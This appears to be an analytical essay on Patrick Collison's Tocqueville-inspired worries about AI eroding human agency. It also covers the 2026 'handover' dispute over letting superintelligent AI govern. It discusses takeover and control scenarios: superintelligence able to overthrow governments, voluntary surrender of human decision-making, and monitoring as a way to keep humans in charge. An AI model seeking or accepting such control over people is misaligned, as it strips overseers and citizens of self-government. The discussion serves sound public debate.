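The ceiling matters if we care about people who will live long after we reach it. Suppose a good future would last a million years. Arriving a year late then loses about a millionth of it, so a year's delay is worth accepting if it raises our chance of getting there by more than one in a million. This assumption favors caution, and many people will reply that the sick and poor of today shouldn't have to wait for the sake of people who may never exist.

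That reply is weaker than it looks, even if we count only people alive now. About 60 million of the world's little over 8 billion people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths, while extinction would kill all 8 billion people. The delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AI could prevent only a third of the deaths, a cut of a quarter of a point would be enough.

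So the disagreement is mostly about how much a delay would improve safety. Christiano now thinks it could help a lot. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. He wants the labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can stop others from stealing their models and research secrets. He also doubts that any single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. If he's roughly right, a delay should easily meet the threshold if researchers use it well, but it might not if they waste it or if it lets a less careful developer take the lead.

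In 2021, Patrick Collison was optimistic about handling existential risks, but he doesn't appear to have said whether that optimism extends to AI. If it does, he would expect a slowdown to improve safety only a little, and his enthusiasm for speed would make sense.

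## What does his November 2026 essay say about AI and human agency?

Collison's essay is about *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville's study of the United States in the 1830s. In the second half, he asks what we can learn from it about AI. The worry he discusses most is that a power can look after people so thoroughly that they lose the will to run their own lives. He posted the essay on X on the evening of 24 November 2026, Pacific time, and keeps the full text on his website.

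Collison rarely says outright in the essay that he agrees with Tocqueville. Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of WordPress, copied a typical paragraph onto his blog the next day under the title *Collison on AI* (Mullenweg, 2026). The paragraph doesn't mention AI and only describes what Tocqueville thought about comfort and self-reliance. Most of what Collison writes about AI itself is phrased as questions.

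Two shorter posts from the same month show that Collison shares at least part of Tocqueville's worry. On 8 November he called the risks of AI "surely very real", but said he was struck by how hard it is to picture things going well. Cured diseases and material abundance sound great to him, but he calls them "just ingredients". He wanted to know whether people would work, how they would share out resources, and whether humans would be in control. On 15 November he asked AI's proponents to describe a whole society in which everything had gone well.

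### Tocqueville's soft despotism

Tocqueville expected democracy to spread and admired what it had achieved in America, but he feared it might lead to a new kind of oppression, now usually called soft despotism. Its rulers would be "guardians" rather than tyrants. They would work to satisfy everyone's wants and be glad to see people happy, as long as they alone decided what happiness required.

The harm would build up slowly. If guardians take care of everything, people have less reason to make decisions, so they make fewer. Their ambitions shrink, and they lose abilities they no longer need. The guardians rarely have to force anyone. Tocqueville wrote that the will is "not shattered, but softened, bent, and guided", and he compared the resulting nation to a flock of timid, industrious animals with the government as shepherd. He thought the guardians would watch over people and provide for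 them as good parents do, but would want them never to grow up.

### From government to AI

Collison connects this to AI through Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent AIs run a rich and peaceful civilisation. AI's proponents often mention the Culture as a desirable future. Collison thinks it's strikingly like the world Tocqueville dreaded, and he quotes Banks's remark that its humans are somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites".

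His most original point is about disagreements. In many hopeful visions of AI, it solves problems that people can't solve because they fail to cooperate. Tocqueville thought citizens learned judgement by arguing such things out in town meetings, juries and associations. Collison writes that when a town decides whether to fund a school, it gets both a decision and practice in governing. An AI might make a better decision, but the town would lose the practice. "We might get better outcomes," he writes, "but will we get better people?"

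Collison doesn't describe how a town would go from taking an AI's advice to depending on it, but it's easy to imagine. Suppose a council lets an AI draft its budget, and the draft is better than anything the councillors would have written. The next year they check it less carefully. After ten years nobody on the council has ever written a budget, so nobody can tell a good one from a bad one. They still vote on it, but the vote is no longer much of a check. Each step was reasonable when they took it and made the next more reasonable, because the AI kept improving while they got worse at budgeting.

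In this story, the AI does what the council asks and does it well. In the usual account of extinction from misaligned AI, the system pursues something its makers didn't intend, and better alignment research makes that less likely. Making the council's AI more reliable wouldn't obviously help, and might speed things up, since people hand over more to a system they trust. Michael Dickens, a writer who favours pausing frontier AI, uses the term "post-alignment risks" for catastrophic risks that would remain even if researchers solved alignment. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) is mostly about coups, terrorism and permanent dictatorship, but a permanent soft despotism would also be a post-alignment risk. It could count as an existential risk too, since the term covers more than extinction, although Collison doesn't call it one.

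A natural objection is that a properly aligned AI would know that people need practice in running their own affairs, and could hold back as a good parent does. That would be much better than the guardians, but people would then govern themselves only because the AI thought it was good for them. Dickens similarly argues that if we still have civil liberties after superintelligence, it will be because whoever controls it lets us keep them.

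One could also object that governments now do far more for their citizens than they did in Tocqueville's day, and people still start companies and quarrel at town meetings. This is a good reason to doubt that being provided for always makes people passive. It's less reassuring about AI, because governments have always needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so had reasons to keep them capable, while a superintelligence might not need us for anything.

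### Work, conquest and numbers

Collison takes two other warnings from Tocqueville, one of them about work. Tocqueville condemned slavery for its cruelty and also thought it had damaged the slaveholders by making work dishonourable. He found better harvests and more elegant homes in Ohio, which rejected slavery, than in Kentucky, which allowed it. Collison observes that slaveholders who had escaped manual labour didn't use their free time to create great things, and he asks whether AI could make work dishonourable too.

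The comparison is weak evidence about AI. Slaveholders looked down on work partly because they looked down on the people they forced to do it, and relying on machines needn't create the same contempt for work. Slavery also stopped many Kentuckians from benefiting from their own work, which would have hurt the state's economy regardless of how it affected the slaveholders' characters.

Collison makes a better argument in his 15 November post. Adam Smith and Montesquieu thought commerce improved people by rewarding them for making things that others value, and Mozart and Dickens both worked for money. Collison argues that this reward disappears if AI makes human labour redundant. He accepts that one person might use the freedom well, but doubts that a whole society would still produce the next Mozart. He answers the obvious counterexample, rich amateurs such as Victorian England's gentleman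 scientists, by saying that they lived in societies shaped by commerce and presumably believed that their work wouldn't exist unless they did it themselves.

Chess is some evidence against him, because people still devote their lives to it even though computers have long been better at it. Collison accepts that people may keep wanting human work in some fields, perhaps ceramics, but he doesn't expect this to save scholarship. That seems right for research people value mainly for its results, because a patient wants the best drug regardless of who discovered it.

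In his other, much darker warning, Collison describes European technology as "a kind of superintelligence" relative to that of Native Americans. Tocqueville believed that the settlers had ruined Native societies through violence and displacement, and that contact itself had also disrupted their cultures so much that they stopped functioning. Collison adds that some Pacific islands suffered in a similar way with less violent dispossession. He notes that AIs greatly outnumber humans in many visions of the future, and finds "a cautionary suggestion" in this history. The harm wouldn't require AIs to be hostile or to look after us. But it's hard to know how much of the damage came from contact alone, because introduced diseases killed huge numbers of people in both places. Tocqueville also wrongly predicted that Native Americans were "doomed to perish".

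On 8 November Collison had raised a different problem with numbers. If AIs have any moral worth, and there are soon quadrillions of them, a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare would have to put their interests ahead of ours. With one quadrillion AIs and 8 billion people, each AI would need to count for about eight millionths of a person for their total to match ours. Collison thinks that anyone who can't accept this has to deny that AIs can have moral worth, that utilitarianism is right, or that AIs could become so numerous. There may be another way out, because the totals matter only where interests conflict. AIs that wanted little of what we want could outnumber us harmlessly, though both would presumably want energy.

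### The handover dispute

Collison posted the essay during an argument about "handover", which means voluntarily letting AI systems take control of humanity's major decisions. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo had helped start the argument on 11 November. Teslo (2026) reported in *Handing over humanity* that many people she met in San Francisco regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. A man who builds AI at a big lab told her it wasn't his preference, but he saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it was much better than everybody dying. She also discussed the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and ours if we had one and were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

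It's hard to say how common this view is. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover (Williams, 2026, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*). She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay, so her estimate is an impression, not a survey result. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the term to a larger audience on 16 November (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

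Collison knew Teslo's work and in August had mentioned her writing on culture. But he posted his request for a clearer picture of the good outcome three days before her essay came out, so he didn't get the complaint from it. He doesn't use the word "handover" in any of his November posts on AI.

On 25 November the dispute became one between companies. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She quoted Meta's top AI leader, Alexandr Wang, as saying that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman as wanting people to have agency over the future. The timestamp encoded in the ID of Collison's X post shows that he posted at 03:25 UTC, about six and a half hours before her article appeared, so he can't have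 been replying to it.

He doesn't name Anthropic or any other AI company either, but he mentions Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, which gave Dario Amodei the title of a 2024 essay. In that essay Amodei suggested, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources to humans. But the poem was well known in computing long before that. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) says it inspired California's hardware hackers in the 1970s. Collison also writes that AI leaders sometimes compare future humans to pets. That fits Elon Musk better than Amodei, since Mills reports Musk predicting that we'll be "like pet Labradors". As a Meta director, Collison has ties to one side of this dispute, but there's no sign that he was writing for it.

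Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) quotes him as saying that we should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, believes Amodei's denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he could find to a contrary view was a 2023 Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Williams doesn't believe the denial, and points to Amodei's writing and to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that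 nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace us, whatever the builders say about democracy. Collison's argument doesn't depend on who is right about Amodei, because a town can lose the habit of governing itself without anybody having planned it.

### Is there an alternative?

Mowshowitz opposes handover too, but he thinks its other opponents have no plan. Every alternative he knows of seems to him worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. Parekh, for example, wants billions of AIs working for eight billion people instead of one or two running everything. Dickens, who has considered a similar idea, warns that it won't happen automatically and that spreading powerful AI widely increases the catastrophic risks from competition. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that monitoring, with help from aligned AIs, can keep humans in charge. Mowshowitz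 replies that even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

This objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants superintelligence soon and humans to stay in control. It's less of a problem for Collison's essay, because a danger can be real even if nobody has a remedy. The objection makes his worry more urgent. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that if we can't find a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one.

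Collison doesn't go that far. He comes closest to a remedy when he asks which philosophies, religions or other ideas would help us use AI well, since Tocqueville thought religion kept Americans from doing rash things that their laws allowed. On 8 November he also said that the changes between 1700 and 1900 came slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes, whereas AI may transform humanity within a couple of years. That's a reason to go slower, if we can, but he didn't say we should.

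### Handing over tasks

Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but he thinks it's often desirable to let it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. Mowshowitz also thinks it's uncharitable to treat every transfer of decisions as surrender, since he already leaves some to his coding agent. They're right that delegating a task isn't the same as giving up government. People still vote, even though they have always relied on doctors and engineers who know more than they do.

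But soft despotism can also begin outside government. Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine*, which also applies Tocqueville to AI, describes a power that takes over the work of running our lives "one task at a time". It therefore matters which tasks we hand over. Driving is a skill we can lose with little effect on citizenship. But a person who lets an AI settle disputes with her neighbours, choose a school policy and decide how she votes is giving up the practice that Tocqueville cared about, even if every law still leaves those decisions to her. Amodei's distinction protects people's legal right to decide, but not their ability to use it.

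### AI that gives people more control

Collison's own posts contain good evidence that AI can increase people's agency. On 31 October he described adding a text box to the apps he had made for himself, where users can type a change for an AI agent to make. Another user made 150 improvements within days. Collison found this empowering and compared it to Smalltalk and HyperCard, older systems that let users modify their own software. Earlier that month he predicted that personal agents would help customers deal with companies that profit from their inattention, for instance when they forget to cancel a subscription. He added that this assumes the agents are on the customer's side.

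In both cases a person still decides what she wants, and the AI makes it easier to get. It's less clear what people gain when the AI does nearly everything. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked Claude to optimise a speedrun of the video game Pokémon Blue, an attempt to finish the game as fast as possible. The friend had never speedrun the game, and after a couple of days of prompts he had a world record. He achieved something he couldn't have done before, but he probably didn't become much better at the game.

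The user with 150 improvements is a more hopeful example, because that person had to notice what was wrong with the software and think of something better. A more capable agent might do that too. Many people would like the convenience, and for an app it probably wouldn't matter. It would matter more if people came to rely on AI in the same way to notice what was wrong with their town.
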